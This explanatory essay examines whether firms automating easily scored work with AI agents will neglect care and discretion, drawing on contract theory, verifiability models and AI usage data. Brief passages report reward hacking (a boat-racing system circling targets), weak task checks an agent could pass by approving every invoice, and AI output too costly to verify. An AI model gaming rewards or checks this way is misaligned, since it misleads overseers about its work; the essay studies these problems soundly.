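# Does automating only measurable work neglect what is hard to measure?

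## What exactly is being claimed?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Firms use AI agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Much of that work produces results that a firm can count, such as tests passed, forms completed or minutes per call. But firms and their customers also value a good deal that nobody counts, such as a clerk bending a rule for a good reason or mentioning something odd to a colleague. The worry is that firms will automate the countable work first, and that care, discretion and other uncounted parts of work will then decline across whole organizations. The opposing view is that automating the countable work leaves people more time for the rest.

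Versions of the worry are older than today's AI agents. In *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) argued that machine learning would widen an existing gap between our ability to pursue easy-to-measure goals and our ability to pursue hard-to-measure ones. For instance, it is easier to reduce reported crime by trial and error than to prevent crime. His post was about whole societies gradually losing control of their direction. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which firms can run AI agents far faster than people can check the output, and they warn of a "Hollow Economy" with high nominal output and little real benefit. The claim about firms is narrower than either of these and easier to test.

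### Principals, agents and incentive contracts

Economists call whoever wants work done the principal and whoever does it the agent. In this older usage, the agent is a person. For example, a bank is a principal and its call handlers are its agents. An incentive contract ties the agent's pay to some measure of results.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a plain-language guide to that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains that such contracts are needed because the two sides' interests differ and the principal can't fully observe what the agent does. An employee who always acted in the interest of both sides could have a fixed salary. Economists call incentives high-powered when pay depends strongly on measured results and low-powered when it depends on them weakly. High-powered incentives have a known hazard called the multitask problem, in which rewarding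 one measured duty draws effort away from unmeasured duties that compete for the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) formalized this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract to a reward function, the rule that gives an AI system credit for what it does in training. People write both in advance, and they can't foresee or describe every case. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

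Unlike an employee, who has interests of their own, an AI agent in principle has only the goal its designers set, so it has no reason to slack off. The trouble arises when the goal as written differs from what the designers meant. Employees sometimes do what was meant anyway, out of conscience or pride in their work. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything in an AI agent does the same.

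### Measurable and hard-to-measure work

A measurable task is one whose result someone can score easily, soon and reliably enough to reward or train on. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives stricter conditions for a task to be easy to train an AI system on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions.

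Hard-to-measure value is anything that matters to the firm, its customers or others but has no cheap and reliable score. The work that creates it need not be difficult or highly skilled. Asking a new widower whether anyone is with him takes four seconds, and no metric records it. A mathematical proof, by contrast, may take years to find, but a computer can check it if someone writes it in the right form. What counts as hard to measure can also change. Catalini and colleagues define non-measurable work as tasks that people cannot successfully measure "yet", because measuring them is too difficult or expensive or privacy rules forbid it.

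A bank might score each call to its telephone help desk on how long it lasts and whether it resolves the customer's problem. It would count the problem as resolved if the customer doesn't call again within a week. It would have no score for noticing that a caller is confused, grieving, or moving money on a fraudster's instructions. Noticing such things is a tacit duty, meaning useful work that no job description or metric records. Setting aside the usual paperwork for the grieving caller takes discretion, the freedom to depart from a rule when a case calls for it.

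Both of the bank's scores are proxies for what it really wants. The resolution score can even improve when a call goes badly, because the bank counts a call as a success if the customer doesn't ring again that week. A widow who gives up in despair doesn't ring again, and neither does a man who has just sent his savings to a thief and hasn't found out.

The example is invented, but it is close to real practice. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, looked at how firms treat customers who are ill, bereaved or otherwise at risk. Its *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) records that firms often monitored the outputs of their processes, such as call metrics or the time taken to transfer funds after a death. Some monitored only the data they already had, such as whether staff had followed the firm's procedures on calls. The regulator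 points out that this doesn't directly measure how the customer fared.

### Seeing a result, proving it, scoring it

"You can't measure care" runs together three different problems.

A supervisor who listens to a recording can often tell at once whether the call handler picked up on a caller's distress. It is harder to prove this to a tribunal if the handler's bonus depends on it and the two of them disagree. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, lawyers and economists call something non-contractible if nobody can observe it, or if people can observe it but whoever enforces the contract can't verify it at reasonable cost. A kind tone of voice is plausibly non-contractible in the second sense.

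Then there is volume. If the desk takes 100,000 calls a month and each lasts ten minutes, listening to all of them takes about 16,700 hours, or the full-time work of more than a hundred people. The supervisor's ear is as good as ever and the bank still has no score. Catalini and colleagues make this point about AI agents in particular: someone who can judge the output of one agent may be unable to judge a hundred running at once, because the limit is hours rather than understanding. They write the cost of verifying a task as

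$$c_H = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}}{S_{nm}}$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $t_{fb}$ is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and $S_{nm}$ is the expert's stock of experience. Experience cuts the cost by letting the expert judge early, though it also tends to raise the wage. For call length the delay is nil. For fraud it may be weeks, and this is a case where proof and scoring come apart. A bank statement would convince any court that the customer lost the money, but it arrives too late, and such cases are too rare, to grade Tuesday's calls.

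A firm can act on results that it can see but can't prove or count. It can use subjective evaluation, where a manager judges performance without a fixed formula, and promote the handler who is good with frightened people. It can also try to make those results easier to count. The FCA's examples of good practice include using AI to help identify signs that a customer is vulnerable. Software that flagged distress on every call would let the firm score part of the handler's tacit duty, but it would do so through a new proxy, with new errors.

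### Five links

The claim that automation leads organizations to neglect hard-to-measure value is really a chain of separate claims.

1. Firms put AI agents where scoring is easy. The bank hands over balance queries and lost cards long before bereavements. Wei offers a technical reason to expect this, which he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

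2. The AI agents do not perform the unscored duties attached to those tasks. Now and then a caller reports a lost card because a relative has been taking money, and an experienced handler hears that something is off. If the AI agent hears it too and passes the call to a person, the chain breaks here.

3. The remaining staff do not make up the loss. This is where the opposing case has most to offer. Handlers who no longer deal with lost cards could spend half an hour with the widow. But the bank may cut their jobs instead, and even if it keeps them, the caller with the thieving relative may never get through to one.

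4. The loss spreads beyond the automated unit. The fraud team may have relied on handlers to mention strange calls, and new staff may have learned to deal with distress by first dealing with lost cards. Managers who like the help desk's dashboard may ask for one in the branches. Without some such route, the bank has a worse help desk and is otherwise the same bank.

5. Nothing corrects it, or at least nothing does so before much harm is done. Complaints, regulators and departing customers all push the other way. paulfchristiano expected people to cope for a while by spotting bad proxies and improving them, and to fail later, once the systems had become too complex for human reasoning. Catalini and colleagues are less fatalistic and describe forces that could prevent the drift, among them tools that condense an AI agent's behaviour into signals an expert can check.

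The whole chain can look unlikely even when each link looks likely. Someone who gives each of the five links an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33%. Weaker claims can still be true if a link fails. If AI agents miss distressed callers and no one else helps them, those callers are worse off even if the rest of the bank is unaffected.

### What "systematically" adds

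An AI agent at a bank might freeze an honest customer's account one day and clear a dishonest customer the next. If it makes enough errors like these, the bank should switch it off, but they don't show that automation neglects what is hard to measure.

For the claim to hold, the errors have to follow a pattern that someone could have predicted. Scored results should hold steady or improve while unscored ones get worse, and the damage should be greatest where the proxy is furthest from what people care about. A fall in repeat calls while more customers lose money to fraud would fit this pattern. If call times, repeat calls and the treatment of grieving customers all get worse together, a bad product is the likelier explanation.

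Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the misspecification of rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They argue that the written goal will nearly always differ from the real one, but this doesn't establish in which direction the difference will shift behaviour. An AI agent that had learned good manners in training might be more patient with a confused caller than its reward required. If it were consistently more patient, that effect would also be systematic, in the direction the opposing view predicts.

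### Compared with people who also have targets

The AI agent should be compared with real handlers, who have call-time targets, long shifts and scripts, rather than with an ideal handler who is unhurried, perceptive and free to help. The FCA surveyed 725 firms and 1,500 consumers and looked closely at how seven banks and building societies handled bereavement and power of attorney (the legal right to act for someone else). In some cases staff did not adapt their approach to people in acute distress. One customer was required to visit a branch to prove their identity even though that wasn't feasible. Some call handlers did not look at the notes their firm held on a customer's circumstances.

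The consumer survey gives a rough idea of how much vulnerability the old arrangement detected. Only 4 in 10 people with some vulnerability had ever told a financial firm about it, and 19% felt their provider had encouraged them to. Of those who had told a firm, 57% felt the provider cared. The FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*, an overview of the same review, concludes that vulnerable consumers still report worse outcomes than others.

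These figures are a limited baseline because they come from what customers recall about firms in general, so they don't measure what share of distressed callers a handler would notice on a given day. They also don't isolate the effect of call-time targets on care, although the regulator counts removing or adjusting those targets as good practice for staff who deal with vulnerable customers. But they do show that human handlers miss such callers too, so an anecdote about an AI agent that missed a bereaved caller is weak evidence.

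The comparison also has to cover the same work. Once an AI agent takes the simple calls, the human staff are left with the hard ones. Their calls then take longer on average and their customers are less happy, even if the staff are as attentive as before. Anyone comparing the staff's results before and after would mistake this for a decline in their work. Randomly assigning similar calls to people and AI agents avoids the problem, as long as someone then finds out what happened to the callers.

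### Neglect and deliberate trade-offs

Even if the AI agent misses more than people did, that may not be neglect. Firms routinely give up some quality to lower costs, and customers often want them to.

Suppose the bank's AI agent saves £5 on each of 100,000 calls a month, or £500,000 in total. It also misses 20 frauds a month that human handlers would have stopped, and at an average loss of £10,000 these add £200,000 in losses. If the bank estimated both figures, compensated the victims and went ahead, it made a trade-off, and arguably a sensible one. If it looked only at the savings, it neglected the fraud losses, even though its callers got the same treatment. If the agent missed 80 frauds a month instead of 20, the losses would reach £800,000, and going ahead would be a bad decision even for a bank that had estimated both figures.

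It matters who bears the loss. If the bank doesn't compensate the victims, even the version with 80 frauds looks profitable on its books. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a related result from 1997 by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny about private contractors that run public services such as prisons. A contractor has stronger incentives than a government-employed manager both to improve quality and to cut costs at the expense of quality, and the incentive to cut costs is typically too strong. The contractor may know exactly what it is giving up, so its choice can be deliberate and still be bad for the public. Judging whether a choice is "sensible" therefore has to include its effects on the people it affects, as well as on whoever makes it.

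Regulators sometimes state the trade-off explicitly. In an assessment of costs, the FCA's *Guidance on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* accepts that firms may need to adjust performance indicators because staff will spend longer with these customers. It also accepts that profits may fall in the short term, with benefits to the firms later. A bank that weighs this and keeps its call-time targets has made a deliberate choice, whether or not it is a good one.

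A loss that a firm chose and one it didn't notice can look identical to an outsider reading the service figures. The difference is mostly in whether the firm estimated the loss before it deployed the AI agent, whether it kept checking afterwards, and what it did when it learned the size of the damage. A firm that reverses course as soon as it finds out probably hadn't meant to accept the loss.

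## Do firms put AI agents where results are easiest to score?

Economists have tried for more than twenty years to predict which work machines will take over, and their latest answer is work that is easy to score. Much of the evidence for this answer also fits the earlier ones, so those still matter.

### From rules to scores

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into routine tasks, such as adding up a payroll, and non-routine tasks, such as persuading a customer. Routine tasks followed rules that a programmer could write down. The division suited the computers of the time, which followed programmed instructions. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) traces such machines back to the Jacquard loom of 1801.

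Autor explains the limit of rule-following machines with a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We know more than we can tell." Most people can see that a friend is upset, but few could state the rule they use to tell. Programmers can't write code for a rule that nobody can state. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, and for decades it kept computers from doing a great deal of ordinary work.

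Machine learning loosened the limit, because a system can learn patterns from examples even when nobody can put those patterns into words. In 2017, Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell published a list in *Science* of what makes a task suitable for machine learning. Their criteria included well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, and clear feedback on whether the system had met its goal, so measurement was already one of several conditions.

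*What Gets Measured, AI Will Automate* (Catalini, Wu and Zhang, 2025), an article for managers, treats measurability as the main factor in what gets automated. In a formal model the next year, Catalini and colleagues distinguish work that people can measure from work that they can't, whether or not it is routine. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Karpathy draws a similar contrast from the programmer's side, between hand-written software, which automates what people can specify, and trained software, which automates what they can verify.

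Some work falls on different sides of the two lines. On the 2003 account mathematicians were safe, because nobody can write down the rules for finding a new proof, but on the new account they are exposed, because a computer can check the proof. Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, slides for a public meeting in California, lists education, complexity and prestige among the things people used to think protected a job. Reading a scripted fraud warning to a caller is an example of the reverse. The task is routine enough for a recording to do, but it is hard to find out whether the warning does any good.

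### Two costs and four zones

Catalini and colleagues give every task two costs. The cost to automate it is

$$c_A = \frac{\mathcal{H}}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ stands for how much someone would have to measure to pin the task down, $K_C$ is computing power, $A$ is public knowledge and $K_{IP}$ is the private data that firms hold. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The second cost is the verification cost $c_H$ from the bank example, which rises with the wait for the truth and falls with the checker's experience. Computing power does nothing to $c_H$ directly, so the two costs move apart.

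In the model, automating a task pays when $c_A$ is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. People can afford to check the result when $c_H$ is below the verification budget, which is the most anyone will pay for the check. These two thresholds divide work into four zones. The jobs below are illustrations.

| Zone | Automating it | Checking it | A job mostly in the zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
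| Safe Industrial | cheap | affordable | payroll clerk |
| Runaway Risk | cheap | unaffordable | pensions adviser |
| Human Artisan | costly | affordable | tiler |
| Pure Tacit | costly | unaffordable | child-protection social worker |

An AI agent can draft a retirement plan in a minute, but the client won't know for thirty years whether it was a good one. Software can't lay bathroom tiles, though anybody can see whether they are level. A social worker has to win a frightened family's trust in person, and may never learn whether leaving the child at home was right. These differences exist within jobs as well as between them. A payroll clerk's work is mostly in the Safe Industrial Zone, where tasks are easy both to automate and to check, but noticing that a colleague's wages have started going to a new partner's account falls outside it.

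As computing gets cheaper, the tiler's tasks move towards the payroll clerk's zone, and the social worker's tasks move towards the adviser's. Verification may also become more expensive if fewer juniors gain the experience to do it.

Catalini and colleagues summarize the danger as a measurability gap, $\Delta m = m_A - m_H$, the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The gap is a rough gauge because the two shares can cover different tasks. If, out of 100 tasks, agents can do 60 cheaply and people can afford to check 60, the gap is zero. But if only 40 tasks are in both groups, agents can cheaply do 20 that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues say the danger comes from such tasks, which they call the Runaway Risk Zone, and acknowledge that the gap can understate how many there are.

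The model only partly supports the claim that firms put AI agents where results are easiest to score. Firms in the model decide whether to automate a task by comparing $c_A$ with the wage. They ignore the cost of verification, so they also automate work that is too expensive for them to check. A task can also become cheap to automate without being scored, because more public knowledge lowers $c_A$. For example, the public record contains many condolence letters, though there is no reliable way to grade them. The model therefore gives a reason to expect firms to automate easily measured work first, but not to expect them to stop there.

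### Why a score might attract automation

The most concrete reason is how models are trained. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that developers first train a language model to imitate mostly human-written text by predicting what comes next. To turn it into a reasoning model, they add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for succeeding. This requires a way to tell success from failure a great many times without a person checking. According to Karpathy, a task must allow a fresh start for each attempt, attempts that use few resources, and an automatic reward. On tasks that don't, models have to rely on imitation or on skills carried over from other training.

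Very few office tasks come with such a reward attached. *UI-Mate*, a paper on AI agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, describes what it takes to build one. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires every check $R$ to satisfy

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the state of the computer at the start and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is a reference state in which the task is complete. That is a low bar. Suppose the task is to approve three particular invoices out of ten. A check that looks only for those three approvals gives 0 at the start and 1 at the end, as required. It also gives 1 to an agent that approves all ten. *UI-Mate* adds a second stage to catch checks that agree with the reference state but miss the point of the instruction. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) uses separate checks for what the agent should complete and what it should leave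 alone. It calls writing new checks costly, since each has to fit its task and tell correct results from plausible mistakes.

How checkable a task is depends partly on how much work people have put into making it checkable. Wei notes that a competition problem is trivial to check once somebody has written the answer key, and good test cases do the same for code. For other tasks, no such preparation helps much. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, add that building a training environment is a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only for tasks that people do on a large scale. Thousands of firms could use the same invoice check, while a check on one charity's grant decisions would be useful only to that charity.

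Firms that buy from suppliers have a different reason to favour work that is easy to score, because they may have to prove whether a supplier met its contract. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory paper, starts from the premise that AI agents make it cheaper to assemble a service from parts sold by different suppliers. It proposes that this matters less as verification costs rise, because an agent can make an analysis cheaper to obtain without making it cheaper to defend. The bank could pay a supplier £1 for every call that isn't followed by another within a week, but it would struggle to write a clause about kindness. The paper predicts that this obstacle will fade where checking is hard only because nobody has built the tools for it yet. Contracts matter less when a firm builds its own agent, since its managers can judge what they see without having to prove it to a supplier.

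Managers may also favor work that is easy to score because they have to justify the project. Savings on call handlers' wages show up in the next set of accounts, while an improvement in how well customers feel looked after doesn't unless someone has set out to measure it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's account of "secret cyborgs", employees who quietly use AI to raise the output their managers count. The same metrics rarely record careful checking, so these employees have little to gain from doing it. If employees respond to the metrics in this way, their managers probably do too.

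Training that makes a model good at code helps everyone who uses it for code, whereas supplier contracts and savings reports matter only to organizations. If those contracts and reports are why scored work gets automated, we should expect firms to favor scored work more than private users of the same model do.

### What firms hand over

Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison of how individuals and businesses use its model, Claude. Individuals mostly use Claude through the Claude.ai website and apps, while businesses can also build it into their own software through a programming interface, or API. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API requests in November 2025 and sorted them by the kind of occupation that normally does the task.

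| | Claude.ai | Business API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Education and library tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Arts, design and entertainment tasks | 11% | 6% |
| User hands over the task with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |

Businesses do tend to use AI agents where results are easy to score. Programmers can test code, and much office work has a right answer, such as the total on an invoice. The tendency had also been growing. The ten most common tasks made up 32% of API traffic, up from 28% three months earlier, and office and administrative work gained three percentage points over the same period. Correcting software errors alone made up a tenth of traffic, while computer and mathematical occupations make up about 4% of US employment.

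Businesses using the API also hand over more of each task than Claude.ai users do. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) classed 77% of API transcripts from August 2025 as automation, where Claude does the task, and 12% as augmentation, where Claude works back and forth with a person. On Claude.ai the split was nearly even. By February 2026, the augmentation share had risen slightly on both (Anthropic, 2026).

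None of this quite tests the claim. Nobody asked the businesses whether they had a way to score the results. The customers all come from one company, whose model is popular with programmers, and Claude itself sorted the transcripts. Many of the requests are single exchanges, so they don't show whether an AI agent was working through a longer task. Firms also have more invoices to process than private users do, whether or not the results can be scored.

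Surveys of firms cover more of the economy but give less detail about tasks. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* notes that 3.7% said yes in autumn 2023 and 9.7% in early August 2025. A quarter of firms in the information sector said yes, about ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. This gap is consistent with firms using AI where results are easiest to score, but it fits equally well with a simpler explanation, which is that information firms do more of their work on computers.

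Fortune (2026) reported on an Anthropic paper which found that AI could in theory cover most tasks in finance, management, law and office administration, among other fields, but that actual adoption lagged. So something besides capability affects which tasks firms hand over to AI, and one possible factor is how easily the results can be scored.

### Is it the score?

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have come closest to measuring the measurability of work across a whole economy. They took 17,951 task descriptions covering 894 US occupations and had an AI model judge how feasible it would be to train a system on each one by reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a body scored zero, which disposed of 43.9% of them. The rest got marks from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how anyone would verify the result, how soon feedback comes and whether software can simulate the setting. The average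 mark, $\bar S$, becomes an index from 0 to 100:

$$RL = \frac{\bar S - 1}{9} \times 100$$

Data entry keyers ranked highest at 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average, 56, followed by office and administrative support at 53. The same two groups lead Anthropic's API traffic, in the same order.

That match is limited evidence that firms put AI agents where results are easiest to verify. With groups this broad, a measure of how much time people spend at a keyboard might match adoption nearly as well. The eight features also tend to rise and fall together, with a single underlying factor accounting for 69% of the variation in the marks. So even if the index fit adoption perfectly, firms might be responding either to ease of verification or to something that goes with it, such as having the work in digital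 form. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say they measure exposure to automation, and they leave the comparison with actual adoption for later work.

They compare their index with an older measure of how much language models, helped by other software, could speed up each occupation's tasks. The correlation is 0.91 across all occupations, mainly because physical work scores low on both measures, but it falls to 0.38 among tasks that don't require physical work. Editors, writers and physicists score high on the older measure and low on trainability, because a language model saves them time but its output is hard to verify. Power plant operators and air traffic controllers score low on the older measure and high on trainability, because they process little text but get quick, clear feedback. These differences could allow a sharper test of where firms put AI agents. If firms follow the trainability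 score, agents should make headway in control rooms sooner than the older measure suggests, though safety rules would make the result harder to interpret.

Other explanations already have some evidence. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) compares very similar tasks in different occupations, which holds the difficulty of scoring roughly constant. A task was 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the step just before it was too, depending on the statistical specification. AI use two steps earlier made a difference of at most 4 points. This pattern would make sense if much of the effort of using AI goes into passing work between machine and person. A firm may therefore give AI a task that nobody can score because it comes right after one that can be scored. For example, the bank's agent might verify a caller's identity, which is easy to score, and then handle the conversation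 that follows.

Having data on a task may matter as much as being able to score its results. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data about it, the data makes machines better at the task, and better machines do more of it. Call transcripts from a help desk would be such data, whether or not the bank had scored the calls. In the model, tasks that start with plenty of data can become far more automated than others. In one version, a small core of sectors automates quickly while the rest of the economy lags until useful data reaches it. The model still ends with full automation if what machines learn on one task helps with others, and chains of such links connect every task to every other.

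Some work also depends on information that nobody has written down. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that businesses using Claude for complex tasks tended to supply long inputs. This is easy for code, since the whole program is usually in one place. But a sales strategy for an important client depends partly on things the account managers know and have never recorded. In such work, it is hard to separate the lack of a score from the lack of information. The handler who knows that old Mr Harris always sounds confused, and notices that today he sounds frightened, is using knowledge the agent lacks to do something the bank doesn't score.

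### Advice, writing and a quick look

Ordinary conversations with AI fit the claim less well, because hardly any of what they produce comes with an automatic score. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) classified what Claude produced in chats and in Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Work-related conversations most often produced documents and reports, followed by explanations and draft emails. At weekends, use shifted towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

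ChatGPT use follows much the same pattern. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues with data from OpenAI, found that writing made up about 40% of work-related messages, while programming made up about 4% of all messages. Relationships and personal reflection came to about 2%, so companionship is a weaker example than its press coverage suggests.

By Anthropic's count, more than 80% of the conversations in which Claude gave guidance were personal, so the advice is limited evidence about firms. The documents and emails are a better objection because they are work that firms pay for. Some business writing is scored afterward, as when a sales team counts replies to its cold emails, but most internal reports are never scored.

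Another finding in the June report seems to go against the claim. Anthropic rated, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation. Calculations and translations had the lowest ratings, although calculations are among the easiest tasks to score. Apps, games and presentations had the highest. This partly follows from what the rating measures, since a presentation leaves much more to decide than a sum. But it does show that people readily hand over choices that have no right answer.

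Catalini and colleagues offer an explanation under which part of the claim still holds. They observe that the first widely used AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Murray's account of their work, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, adds text summaries. Someone who asks for an illustration can tell at a glance whether it is good enough, even though nobody has a formula for a good one. On this view, people first adopted AI where they could easily check its output, and automatic scoring mattered mostly to the developers who trained the models.

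*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) puts the worker's side of this in a formula. A worker who hands a task to AI faces an expected cost of

$$C_a + C_v + (1 - p_a)\,\varphi\,C_w$$

where $C_a$ is the cost of using the AI, $C_v$ the cost of checking, $p_a$ the chance that the AI gets it right, $\varphi$ the chance that the check catches an error, and $C_w$ the cost of doing the task by hand. Suppose a report takes an hour to write. The AI needs two minutes of the worker's time and is right 80% of the time, and a ten-minute check catches every error. The expected cost is 2 + 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 24 minutes, so she uses the AI. If a proper check takes 50 minutes, the cost is 64 minutes and she may as well write the report herself. She could also skip the check, which brings the cost down to two minutes. Whether she does depends on what an uncaught error would cost her.

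Someone who quickly reads a draft reply to a bereaved customer can notice that it is cold, even if no metric would. As long as adoption depends on this kind of checking, a person can still catch problems that no score measures. But in much of the business use in Anthropic's data, the firm's software sends Claude the information, and the result goes straight to a customer or into another program. A firm that runs its help desk this way can score the replies automatically, have someone read a sample, or send them unchecked.

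## How do people respond when only part of their work is measured?

Firms paid people by results long before they had AI agents, so economists know far more about how people respond when only part of their work is measured than about how software responds. Their evidence helps show how much less patient a bank's call handlers may already have become because of call-time targets, and whether handlers who still have those targets would spend the time that AI agents free up on the widow.

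### A worker with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder at teaching, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of whatever the test covered. Most economic models of the time could not represent the opponents' worry because they gave a worker only one task, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives the worker several.

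Take a call handler with two tasks. She puts effort $t_1$ into closing calls, which the bank counts, and effort $t_2$ into noticing how callers are, which it can't measure. The count is $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is luck, with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma_1^2$. The bank pays her

$$w = \alpha_1 x + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed salary and $\alpha_1$ is the bonus rate. Her effort brings the bank a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$ and costs her $C(t_1,t_2)$, both in money. If she dislikes risk, an uncertain bonus is worth less to her than its average, by $\tfrac{1}{2} r \alpha_1^2 \sigma_1^2$, where $r$ measures the dislike.

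She increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost her as much as it pays:

$$C_1 = \alpha_1, \qquad C_2 = 0$$

$C_1$ is the burden on her of doing a little more $t_1$, and $C_2$ is the burden of doing a little more $t_2$. The second equation has a zero because the bank pays nothing extra for noticing. She may still do some noticing, until doing more would start to feel like a burden.

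Now the bank raises the bonus slightly and she closes more calls. To keep $C_2$ at zero, she has to adjust the other task as well:

$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$C_{22}$ is how fast the cost of extra noticing rises as she does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how fast that cost rises as she puts more effort into closing calls. If $C_{12}$ is positive, each extra unit of effort on closing calls reduces her noticing by $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units.

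The salary $\beta$ only divides the gains between her and the bank, so the best bonus is the one that makes $B - C - \tfrac{1}{2} r \alpha_1^2 \sigma_1^2$ as large as possible. One more unit of $t_1$ brings a benefit of $B_1$, loses $B_2 C_{12}/C_{22}$ through the noticing it displaces, and costs her $\alpha_1$ in effort. It also takes a bonus increase of $C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}$ to get that unit out of her, where $C_{11}$ is how fast the cost of closing calls rises, and a larger bonus means more risk. At the best rate the gains and losses balance, which gives

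$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The numerator is the value of a little more counted work minus the value of the uncounted work it displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus when the count is noisy, when she dislikes risk, or when her effort responds only weakly to pay. Measuring the counted task more accurately doesn't solve the problem. Even if the bank removes all the noise from its count, so that $\sigma_1^2 = 0$ and the denominator is 1, the best bonus is still less than $B_1$ as long as the tasks compete.

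For a worked example, let the benefit be $t_1 + t_2$, leave out risk, and let the cost be

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1^2 + t_2^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2 - (t_1 + t_2)$$

The squared terms make work increasingly tiring, the middle term makes each task more tiring the more she does of the other, and the last term is the satisfaction she gets from doing some of each. Her two conditions become $t_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2 - 1 = \alpha_1$ and $t_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1 - 1 = 0$. The last two columns of the table give the benefit minus her cost, first with the tasks equally valuable and then with noticing worth twice as much.

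| Bonus rate | Effort on the count | Effort on noticing | Net value, equal worth | Net value, noticing worth double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A rate of 1 pays her what the counted work is worth to the bank, which would be the right rate if she had no other task. Her counted effort triples, but she stops noticing callers altogether, and the net value is the same as with no bonus. Someone who saw only the count would think the bonus had worked. The best rate is 0.5. If noticing is worth twice as much, the best rate is 0, even though the bank wants more calls closed and can count them perfectly. If the bank could measure both tasks and paid a rate of 1 for each, she would put 1.33 units of effort into each, and the net value would be 2.67 if the two tasks were worth the same.

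The result depends on the sign of $C_{12}$. Suppose instead that closing calls makes noticing easier, perhaps because a handler who knows the procedures by heart has attention to spare. If the middle term of the cost formula is $-\tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2$, a bonus of 1 for closing calls raises her effort on closing calls from 2 to 3.33 and her effort on noticing from 2 to 2.67. So the theory predicts neglect only where measured and unmeasured work compete, which depends on the job.

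### When the best bonus is none

Builders often finish home renovations late. Few homeowners' contracts include a bonus for punctuality, even though delay is disruptive and easy to prove. Commercial builders' contracts often do include one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 offers an explanation. A builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy, careful work and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't. The proposition assumes that the burden on the builder depends only on total attention, that the builder willingly works up to some total $\bar{t}$ without a bonus, and that the job is worth nothing if the unmeasured part gets no attention. The best contract is then a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

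In the proof, a builder who gets no bonus for speed works $\bar{t}$ hours and doesn't care how to divide them between speed and careful work, so the homeowner can ask for the best division. With any bonus, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour of careful work and is no more tiring, so the builder spends every hour on speed and the job is worthless. With a penalty for speed, the builder ignores punctuality, which the homeowner also values.

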